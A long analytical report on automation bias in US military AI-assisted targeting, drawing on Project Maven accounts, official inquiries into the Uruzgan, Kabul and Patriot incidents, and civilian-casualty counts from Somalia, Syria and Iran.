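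Pierson wants wider adoption and gives no figures to support her claim that models outperform people, so readers can't tell how much of this caution is under-reliance. She also concedes that the analysts are partly right. Identifying an object as a tank is often enough for an intelligence report, but a strike may depend on whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, which is much harder to determine with software.

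Her account helps to explain the targeter's behaviour. An NGA analyst puts their own judgement into a report and may have to defend it later, as the British analysts expected to, whereas a targeter passes a nomination to a commander, who makes the decision. Cukor deliberately bypassed the intelligence organisations to bring AI straight to operations, which gave it to people under more time pressure and with less training in imagery. Under-reliance and over-reliance could therefore exist at the same time, with the more cautious users in the jobs where mistakes are easier to correct.

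### Minutes per target

In Manson's extract, an NGA official says that computer vision raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from fewer than 100 to 1,000, and that large language models raised it to 5,000. CSIS repeats the claim and attributes it to the official, whom it describes as anonymous. GZERO Media says that the system could "process" these numbers of targets. All three accounts appear to rest on one person, who doesn't explain how the increase was measured.

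How long that leaves for review depends on the number of reviewers:

minutes per target = (reviewers × hours worked × 60) / (targets × people who check each one)

In exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. The table assumes that each reviewer works 12 hours a day, only reviews targets, and checks each one alone.

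| Targets a day | 20 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 12 hours |
| 1,000 | 14 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 5,000 | 2 minutes 53 seconds | 14 minutes |

These times are generous, because the 20 people in the exercises also had other work, such as matching targets with weapons. If two people had to check each target, the time would halve. If half the detections were false, reviewers would have to look at two for every real target, and the time would halve again, to 43 seconds for each look. That is enough to recognise a tank in a clear picture, but not to rewind the video or find out who lives in a house. To spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets, a unit would need about 70 people who did nothing else.

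Actual strikes have come more slowly. The United States struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran and 11,000 by the 32nd day, an average of about 340 a day. At that average pace, twenty reviewers could have spent 42 minutes on each target. Planners had probably chosen many of the first day's targets before the war, and Manson cautions that the pace was not all due to AI. The 5,000 figure is best read as a claim about capacity. Automation bias would be most dangerous if commanders tried to use all of that capacity.

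Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made another comparison in an interview that Democracy Now! quotes. He said that planning about 1,000 targets in the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. At 12 hours a day, that is about five minutes per target, including any checking. Sankar meant this as praise for a product his company sells, and he said nothing about mistakes, but that pace leaves a person very little time to doubt the software.

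### Who the accounts come from

Nearly everything known publicly about how individual users behaved comes from Manson. Kraus, Hendrix, GZERO Media, The Wire China and Democracy Now! all reviewed her book or interviewed her, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. Kraus says she conducted hundreds of interviews and notes that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years, which leaves other reporters few ways to check her account. He also wonders whether people in the programme sometimes gave her a curated view. Cukor spoke to her every Friday for a year, which may have coloured her picture of his decisions, but her accounts of the analysts who disconnected the software and the targeter who stopped asking questions do not flatter the project.

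Her account also contradicts official ones. Floyd said in 2018 that some of the project's best labellers were service members waiting for security clearances. Manson told The Wire China that the early military volunteers were inconsistent and not good enough, and that some had scrawled expletives on the images. Allen wrote in December 2017 that intelligence users strongly praised the technology, whereas the analysts Manson describes stopped using it. Allen was writing about operations against ISIS, so both accounts may be right. But people promoting a new programme have a reason to pass on praise, and analysts who lose interest in a tool may not bother to complain.

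Think tanks have had access to information that other outsiders lack, but there are limits on what they publish. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents, which describe what the platform can do but not how people use it. Allen, who called Maven a "frankly incredible success" in 2017, co-wrote the CSIS guide. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study by Georgetown University's CSET of how the corps developed the platform, leaves out the details of its use because the platform is still in operation. Readers can learn much more from these sources about how the military bought and built Maven than about what happens when it is wrong.

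### Human approval

Military leaders answer concerns about over-reliance by saying that people make the decisions. CSET quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, who wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". In the same statement, he praised AI for doing in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Manson told Hendrix could mean something more like supervision. Drawing on her reporting in 2023 and 2024, she describes a decision process in which people used to act at six points. With Maven Smart System, software was replacing them at three of these points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at a fourth. A commander still made the final decision to strike.

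Cooper may be right about the final decision, but it is only the last of several steps. If a targeter has accepted a false detection, the commander sees a target that a person has already approved, and may reasonably think that someone checked it. In the US interviews, one participant trusted a targeting system more for this reason. The commander's approval is an independent safeguard only if the commander or someone on the staff examines evidence that did not come from the same detection.

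General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began supporting Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated".

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses raised similar doubts at a congressional hearing in September 2026. They said that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, because AI leaves people less time to intervene. This expert opinion fits the arithmetic above, but it isn't a finding about how Maven's users behave. According to CSIS's summary, an April 2025 Government Accountability Office report on the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its sensors and commanders found duplicated work, no framework to guide the effort and limited awareness of the lessons from experiments. If units don't hear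 what others have learned, each may have to discover for itself where a detector fails.

Maven Smart System may hold some of the records that a proper study would need. People told Manson that the platform could improve accountability because it tags all data so investigators can trace it. She argues that the military should disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to corroborate a target. The logs might show, for example, that a targeter approved 40 detections in ten minutes without opening a second feed. Someone would still have to establish what was at those locations, which may be impossible after a strike.

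## Official inquiries into misread drone video and air-defence alerts

Nobody has published what was at the places where Maven's artillery targeter clicked "accept". After some lethal mistakes, however, investigators have been able to find out what was there from recordings, chat logs and witnesses. They did so after two drone-guided strikes that killed Afghan civilians, in 2010 and 2021. In both cases people misread video and passed the misreading on, and no error is attributed to an AI detector in the public record. Other inquiries examined Patriot missile crews who shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Those crews, by contrast, acted on a machine's label, and official reviewers criticised how far the Army had trained them to trust the system.

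### The convoy in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a 12-member US special forces team and its Afghan partners were at the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, waiting for daylight to search it. Intercepted radio traffic described insurgents massing to attack them. Several miles away, three vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians, including students, shopkeepers, men hoping to find work in Iran and families going to visit relatives.

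Two groups watched the convoy through the cameras of a Predator drone. The drone's crew, in Nevada, had a pilot, a sensor operator who ran the cameras and a third member who read out incoming messages. In Florida, video analysts known as screeners examined the same footage. The Los Angeles Times (2011) reports that the screeners' leader was a civilian contractor, which surprised Major General Timothy McHale, the Army officer who investigated the strike.

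The screeners could not speak to the troops. They typed their observations into a chat program, and the crew decided what to pass on by radio to the team's air controller, who advised the ground force commander, an Army captain. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of a long essay on the strike, follows these exchanges minute by minute and cites McHale's file by page:

| Time | What the screeners typed | How the crew took it | What the crew told the ground team |
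|---|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A possible weapon on a man in the pickup | They thought they had seen a rifle too | A "possible rifle" |
| 05:36–05:38 | One child, then two, at the red SUV | They had seen no children and wanted the call reviewed | "Two possible children" |
| 05:40–05:41 | A man helped a child into the SUV | They saw men wrestling in the pickup | "Potential use of human shields" |
| 07:10 | The vehicles seemed to be leaving the area and were too far away to be outflanking the troops | They replied that it was too soon to tell | Nothing about the screeners' view |
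| After 07:30 | An assessment of who was aboard, later changed to one adolescent | They put the children's age at about 12 | 21 men, no women, two possible children, then "early teens", then one adolescent |

The screeners had qualified their report of a rifle but not their report of children, and the pilot called both "possible" on the radio. He later told McHale that the crew did this whenever they were unsure of a screener's call. The habit was defensible, since the crew had not seen a child themselves, but it hid from the commander that the screeners were more certain of the children than of the rifle. The crew was also more sceptical of reports of children than of reports of rifles. The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children but not rifles, and the sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour.

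The message of 07:10 mattered most. Two F-15 jets had just flown over the convoy, and the vehicles had turned west, away from Khod. The lead screener saw on a digital map that they had already passed every road they could have used to outflank the troops, and typed a second, urgent message saying so. The crew's third member replied that the jets had spooked the convoy. A few minutes later, without mentioning the screeners, he suggested to the crew that the convoy might have called off its attack, then dropped the idea. The pilot told McHale that assuming an attack was the "most conservative call" because it protected the troops, but an officer on McHale's team had understood a conservative call to mean holding fire.

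The screeners made mistakes as well. Their assessment included no women, although there were women in the vehicles.

### How the label hardened

Reports that the people on the video were insurgents became more certain as they passed to people who were not watching it. At 05:36, two minutes after the first report of a possible rifle, the special forces operations centre in Kandahar logged a message from the commander reporting positive identification, from the drone feed, of 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons. The officer on duty, who had held the post for three weeks, made no further entries for two hours and did not wake his superiors.

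The commander had also asked for air support as a precaution, under an informal category that special forces used when they expected a fight. The request passed through several headquarters and reached the helicopter crews as a report of troops already in combat. At about 06:30 a helicopter officer radioed that he was responding to trucks "with heavy weapons" and 35 to 50 Taliban. More than an hour later, the air controller asked the drone crew to look out for a mortar or something of similar size, and the pilot answered that they hadn't seen one yet.

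A helicopter pilot had no access to the video, so he could not have known how weak the evidence was. The operations centre showed the drone feed on a large screen next to a map of the route, and the screeners could reach its staff by chat. The officer who took over there that morning saw that the convoy was moving away from Khod and fetched a military lawyer to review the situation. But by then a colonel further up the chain of command was pressing for a strike, and the helicopters destroyed the vehicles.

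*U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010) gives McHale's main findings that the drone crew reported inaccurately and ignored or downplayed information that the convoy was not an attacking force, and that the command posts failed to give the commander evidence that it was not hostile. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

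The Los Angeles Times' news summary of the inquiry, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), goes slightly further and reports that the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. But the radio record shows that the air controller heard about possible children more than once. He replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous". The doubt reached the troops on the ground in a form they could fit to what they already expected.

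People assigned all of these labels. The electronic aids were cameras, digital maps and a chat program, and analysts did not get Maven's first detectors until nearly eight years later.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 US troops and 169 Afghans at the city's airport. The Pentagon defended the drone strike for weeks before calling it a "tragic mistake" (Michigan Public, 2021). Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then reviewed the strike with a team that interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The full report is classified.

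Before the Kabul drone strike, US forces had intelligence about an imminent attack. An unnamed official told reporters that they believed a white Toyota Corolla matched it, according to The Post Millennial. The driver was Zamarai Ahmadi, an aid worker. A strike cell in Qatar, which directed the operation remotely, followed him around Kabul, for eight hours according to The Intercept (2021). Said, the Pentagon investigator, blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. He told reporters that he had found no violation of the law and no criminal negligence by any individual, but an "aggregate process breakdown" (Roll Call, *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike*, 2021).

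Confirmation bias is a particular danger in video exploitation because most of what people do on a street is ambiguous. Watching for longer can therefore make an error worse. Suppose that, after a tip, analysts give a car a 1% chance of carrying a bomb and then see ten ordinary actions, such as a stop at a house or a man lifting something into the boot. If innocent drivers do these things as often as bombers, the chance is still 1% at the end of the day. But analysts who already suspect the driver might treat each action as twice as likely to come from a bomber. The odds would then double ten times, from 99 to 1 against to about 10 to 1 in favour, a probability of 91%, even though the video had added no evidence to the original tip.

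The Kabul team also missed a detail that did not fit, a child visible in the video of the compound two minutes before the launch. Said told reporters that the team "100% did not pick up on the child", CBS News reports. A study of automation would count this as an omission error if a detector had failed to mark the child. Here people made the same mistake without being misled by a detector, probably because they were concentrating on the car.

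Said's public findings concern how people interpreted the video and communicated with each other, and he did not attribute the misidentification to software. This is weaker evidence against AI involvement than exists in the Uruzgan case. US forces had used Maven's software in Afghanistan by then, and Said did not disclose the specific intelligence behind the strike, so outsiders cannot tell whether a program had helped to select any of it.

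### Errors without a machine

The errors in both strikes look much like automation bias, because people accepted a label, stopped testing it and explained away what contradicted it. If a detector had been running in the Nevada control room, an investigator might well have blamed the crew's certainty on the software. Uruzgan shows that people can reach the same certainty from another person's label and an expectation of attack, so claims about the effect of automation need a comparison with unaided teams. These two strikes show that unaided teams can make such errors, but not how often they do.

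The Uruzgan case also allows a rough separation of automation bias from confirmation bias. Automation bias depends on where a message comes from, and confirmation bias on whether it fits expectations. The rifle call and the child calls came from the same screeners through the same chat window within four minutes, but the crew welcomed the first and resisted the others. Because the source was the same, expectation probably explains much of the difference. The comparison is imperfect, because the crew thought they had seen the rifle for themselves. Still, it suggests that the crew might also have doubted a detector that marked a child in the SUV, and that a unit could rely too much on a tool when it indicates a threat and too little when it indicates there is none.

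A detector like Maven's early ones might have correctly marked three vehicles and some 20 people, but the mistake was about who those people were and where they were going, which the detector would not have settled. Correct boxes on the screen could have made the intelligence look more solid than it was.

### Patriot crews in 2003

Patriot, the US Army's air-defence missile system, uses software to classify the objects its radar tracks. Two shootdowns of friendly aircraft began with errors in that classification. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. In a separate incident, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing one airman.

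The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the first case. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for one coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly and got no reply, most likely because of a power failure that the Tornado's crew couldn't see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules permitted.

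The missing reply was already one of the criteria the software used to classify a missile, so it was not a second piece of evidence, though it may have looked like one. The board thought the criteria were too broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but if it had been a missile, waiting would have been fatal.

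Automation bias also requires that contradicting evidence be available, and the crew had very little. Their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they reached headquarters through another battery's radio and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They made a commission error, but it is doubtful that the error reflected automation bias.

Reviewers criticised the organisation more than the individuals. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The British board found that crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised recognising generic threats instead of spotting false alarms. A general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked researchers to look into what he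 called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley (2007) describes the result in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this was not included in operators' training. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley uses the term automation bias but warns against blaming operators too heavily for doing what the Army had taught them.

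The Defense Science Board's figures show why that training suited the war so badly. Patriot's designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in the 2003 war the system faced nine ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the software had wrongly classified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its missile alerts would have been wrong. An operator who knew only that the software was right about aircraft 99.99% of the time would have trusted the alerts far too much. In the war itself, US units made 11 engagements, of which nine hit missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft.

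### Army and Navy defaults

Kahn and colleagues at CSET compare Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system for ships. Operators can set either system anywhere from manual identification, in which a person decides what each radar track is, to a mode that fires on its own unless a person stops it. Because the technology is similar, they attribute much of the difference in how heavily operators rely on each system to Army and Navy policies.

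| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Guidance from 2002 told crews to fight in automatic engagement mode | Several qualified sailors identify a track, and can do so by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Repeated drills and trust in the system | A 1991 manual warns that the identification equipment may be faulty |
| Shootdown | 2003: crews followed a wrong classification | 1988: a crew disregarded a correct one |

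The Army's default still left people some part in the decision. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement. Kahn and colleagues argue that guidance, drills and the system's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made approval close to automatic. The targeter who clicked through Maven's suggestions also had the formal power to refuse them.

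The Aegis case shows the opposite failure. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack that weekend. Like the Predator crew, they seem to have interpreted the evidence to fit the threat they expected, despite the system's correct output.

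Kahn and colleagues make a plausible case that policy contributed to this, but they rely on doctrine, training documents and a few disasters, and don't count how often either service's operators overrode their system. The Navy manual is from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show what that crew had learned. Patriot crews also had a different job, defending against ballistic missiles that leave little time to think, so the Army had a sound reason to prefer automation in some settings.

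Training was also slow to improve. The Defense Science Board had called for more operator involvement and control, and Hawley's team had asked the Army to reconsider how much expertise the job required. In its report for fiscal 2013, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still judged Patriot training inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements.

The Patriot air-defence crews had about a minute to decide whether to fire a missile at an object that might have been about to kill them. An intelligence analyst reviewing drone video usually has longer, can ask a colleague and produces a report. The Patriot findings are therefore little help in estimating how often analysts accept wrong labels. They are more useful for understanding how an organisation teaches people to rely on a machine, since an intelligence agency also chooses default settings, training and how much of a tool's error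 record to share with its users.

### What an inquiry can establish

An inquiry can recover things that no participant would report in an interview. The drone pilot never knew what the helicopter crews had heard, and the screeners had no access to what the pilot told the ground team. McHale had both, along with interviews at every level of command, so the label "possible rifle" can be traced from one headquarters to the next. The British board had the Tornado's data recorder and wreckage. Such inquiries also usually establish ground truth, which is what accounts of analysts' work most often lack.

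Outsiders can check such findings only if the military releases the file. The American Civil Liberties Union hosts McHale's investigation in 28 parts, including *Uruzgan Investigation (Part 5 of 28)* (2011), and the Los Angeles Times obtained the radio transcript. Readers can therefore see that the air controller did hear about children. For Kabul, the public received a one-page summary and a press briefing, so outsiders cannot judge which observations from the eight hours misled the team.

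Even full access may not let investigators establish what happened. The Defense Science Board wrote that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents. Investigators also emphasize different causes. A Pentagon news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the British aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the transponder had failed but listed seven other contributory factors, most of them involving Patriot or the way the coalition managed its airspace. Central Command and the British board were each examining an ally's mistakes as well as their own side's. Witnesses have interests too, and a pilot explaining a fatal decision to a general has good reason to describe it as the cautious choice.

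The larger weakness is selection, because inquiries follow only those disasters that come to light. After the Uruzgan strike, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, despite drone video of women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes. No one holds an inquiry when a crew dismisses a screener's correct call and no strike follows, or when a crew rightly overrules a wrong one. Without those cases, the inquiries can't show whether a habit that appears in every disaster is just as common on uneventful nights. Up to 40 US Patriot batteries deployed for the war with much the same training, and most never fired on a friendly aircraft, so training alone can't explain why two did.

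Hindsight is harder to remove from these inquiries. Said acknowledged this when he told reporters that he had "the luxury of time" to review the data over weeks, while the strike team had hours, according to Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. His reviewers also knew that children had died, so they knew to look for a child. Hawley's team had a similar problem, because the general who commissioned their study assumed that such incidents had become almost inevitable and wanted to know how the Army had reached that point.

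The military could test for hindsight bias by showing the Kabul footage and the original intelligence to analysts who do not know the outcome, mixed in with footage of other suspect cars, some harmless and some not. If most of these analysts also missed the child, the main problem would probably be the task or the original intelligence, and disciplining or retraining one strike team would do little to prevent the next mistake.

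## Strikes and casualty counts after AI entered targeting

Inquiries start with strikes that went wrong, but a count of every strike in a campaign also includes those that harmed no civilians. It could in principle show whether mistakes became more or less common once analysts had machine outputs. In November 2026 Airwars, which records civilian harm from military action, and the news site The Intercept published such a count for Somalia, one of the first places where US forces used Project Maven's detectors. Most other public evidence comes from single strikes, including one near Barisha in Syria in 2019 and one on a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

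### Somalia before and after Maven

Manson's book dates the detectors' arrival in Somalia to December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, gives the counts for the two years on either side of that date. Deaths per strike are the number of deaths divided by the number of strikes.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
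|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore reflect the faster pace of strikes, and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike.

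Some of the higher rate may be due to chance. One in seven is about nine of 64 strikes, and one in five is about 31 of 153. If the risk had been the same throughout, a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four. Deaths per strike are even less stable, because one more strike that killed ten people would have raised the earlier figure from 0.39 to 0.54.

### What else changed in 2017

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened these rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. US forces also made more use of private contractors. According to Bot Mutiny, The Intercept names all of these as contributing factors.

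Looser rules could produce the pattern in the table without any software. If the later period included 64 strikes like the earlier ones, with the same 25 deaths, the other 89 strikes would have killed 54 people, or 0.61 each. That higher rate is plausible if commanders were approving the extra strikes on weaker evidence.

Strikes had also begun to increase before Maven arrived near the end of 2017. Airwars lists a record 29 strikes that year, compared with the 14 a year reached under President Obama. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* counts 219 in Trump's first term and 51 in Joe Biden's four years. Maven continued under Biden, so the software alone can't have determined the number of strikes.

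Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism used Airwars data to study 884 US and coalition air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia. According to Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia*, they linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and found that night attacks caused the largest share of casualties. A change in the proportion of night strikes could therefore also have affected the Somali casualty figures.

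### Who counted the dead

The US military's count is much lower. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document in which US Africa Command listed 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The command may also have classified every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. The Intercept (2020) reported that looser targeting standards might lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants, in which case the official count of civilian deaths could stay flat while the real number rose.

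Airwars draws on local reports, which avoids that problem but raises questions of attribution. Its archived page *US Forces in Somalia*, which covers nearly 19 years from 2007, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from declared or likely US actions. The newer investigation's minimum figures for just the four years around Maven's arrival add up to 104, more than the archived page's minimum for the whole period. The newer investigation probably also includes alleged strikes that nobody has firmly tied to the United States. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the material from before 2019, so the organization collecting the reports also changed during the later period.

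### Why the count cannot isolate reliance

The before-and-after comparison divides strikes by the date the software arrived, which doesn't show whether analysts used it. The analysts at Baledogle soon stopped using the first algorithms, so Maven may have contributed to few of the first strikes after that date. Outsiders can't check, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept itself says this makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about AI's role in civilian harm.

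A full list of the strikes that used Maven would still not show how much analysts relied on it. Civilian deaths could rise because analysts accepted false detections, possibly from automation bias, or because correct detections gave commanders more vehicles to strike under loose rules. Deaths could also rise because analysts relied on the system too little and dismissed a correct output showing civilians nearby.

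The figures are also compatible with the software having reduced deaths. If the new rules alone would have pushed the rate to 0.7 deaths per strike, the actual 0.52 would be an improvement. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Airwars' version of the investigation, finds no evidence that AI reduced harm, despite its advocates' claims. That is a fair answer to them, but it doesn't show that AI increased harm. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but Bot Mutiny's summary of Palantir's reply includes no figures.

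A useful study would compare strikes made with the detector to strikes made without it under the same rules, and record what the software showed and what analysts did about it. The military has disclosed a little of this for a few strikes. In February 2024 Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said Maven's algorithms had helped to identify targets in Iraq and Syria. In that statement, she did not say who checked the software's suggestions. People on the ground reported up to three civilian deaths, and according to Airwars the Pentagon later admitted one.

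Investigating individual strikes may not help either if investigators check only whether personnel followed procedure. People can follow procedures and still act on a false label if the procedures don't require anyone to test it. In April 2018 a US drone strike in Somalia killed a woman and a child travelling in a truck. Sahan Journal reports that a Pentagon investigation acknowledged the deaths and found that personnel had followed standard operating procedures.

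### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm labourer named Barakat home from work at an olive press. According to Manson's book, which Shabibi cites, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat told NPR that helicopters arrived and suddenly hit them. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

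These facts show the order of events but very little about how anyone weighed the detection. The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) gives the same short account as Shabibi and omits the software's confidence score, how long anyone watched the vehicle, and whether the commander knew that an algorithm had spotted it.

The detection seems to have been correct, since there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was to treat the men inside as a threat, a judgement that a vehicle detector can't make. The strike would be a case of automation bias if the video or another source suggested that the men were harmless and the commander gave more weight to the alert. But a commander in the middle of a raid might have reacted the same way to a soldier who pointed out the vehicle, as the Uruzgan strike suggests.

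Maven alerted the commander to the vehicle, which might otherwise have passed unnoticed. Missing it would have been better for the three men but dangerous for the raiders if the vehicle had carried gunmen. A tally of objects that the software found and people missed would count the Barisha detection as a success, along with that of the person hiding in the bushes in Somalia.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, so outsiders don't know what the military believes about the men in the vehicle or what evidence it had when the helicopters fired.

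### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US war with Iran, an American missile struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. Estimates of the toll range from about 120 children to more than 175 civilians in all.

People suspected almost at once that AI had played a part in the attack. *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a 13 March entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, stated that Maven's recommendations had contributed to it. The OECD labels this text as AI-generated and says that it does not represent its official views, so anyone who repeated it as a finding was relying on a machine output. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress also wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in the Iran strikes.

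Officials soon told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who thought the site had probably come from a target list that US forces had compiled over decades and checked by hand. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2026 it had its own walls and entrance, but the military's records still listed the site as a military facility.

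The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, explains how the record stayed wrong. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and noted them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool wasn't linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

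Some reporting suggests that AI may have contributed to the strike. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an "AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision". This seems to conflict with the account of an old list checked by hand, though software could have pulled the old record into a new ranking. Bloomberg later reconstructed the Pentagon's investigation from officials familiar with it, who listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. That reporting does not show that an AI system chose the school on its own.

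The official findings could settle some of this, but the Pentagon has held them back. It opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July the military had also delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, report that members of Congress called for the findings that month. In mid-October Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, said that the report had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

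### An old record and automation bias

Relying on an outdated database can resemble the weak form of automation bias. A planner sees an official label on a screen, accepts it and does not look at the evidence against it. At Minab that evidence included a playground and sports markings visible from above, and Iranian business listings that named the school.

But a person entered the label, which was accurate at the time, and no algorithm misread an image. Planners could have made the same mistake with a paper map, and US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. It is also unclear how much of the contradicting evidence the people who approved the strike could readily have found. The analyst's note was in a system that didn't feed the target database, and reviewers who trusted the entry had little reason to compare new satellite pictures with old ones.

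Training people to doubt software would do little if they treat the database entry as a fact that human colleagues have checked. It would be more useful to show each target's last review date and require new imagery when that date is too old.

Software can make an old human label part of a new machine output. When Maven draws on an old entry and shows the site among ranked targets, the user might reasonably assume that a system with so many sources has cross-checked it. Speed also increases the number of old errors that lead to strikes. If one record in 1,000 were badly out of date, the 1,000 targets struck on the first day would include about one such site, and the 11,000 struck by the 32nd day would include about 11.

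There may also have been fewer people to catch these errors. According to Air Force Times, Politico reported that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one. If the cuts contributed to errors in Iran, their effect would be wrongly attributed to AI in a simple comparison of casualty counts from before and after its use in targeting.

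### Whether AI would have caught the error

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake because software can take in more information than a human-led system. A closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict also thinks AI could help militaries improve their record, provided humans remain accountable.

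The case is plausible but untested, since it rests on what the software could have examined. US forces already had computer vision that could compare satellite images of a site. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would usually request that check if they noticed an anomaly, so it depended on them having doubts, which they did not. An analyst did notice the changes in 2019, so better detection would have helped only if the result had reached the target database.

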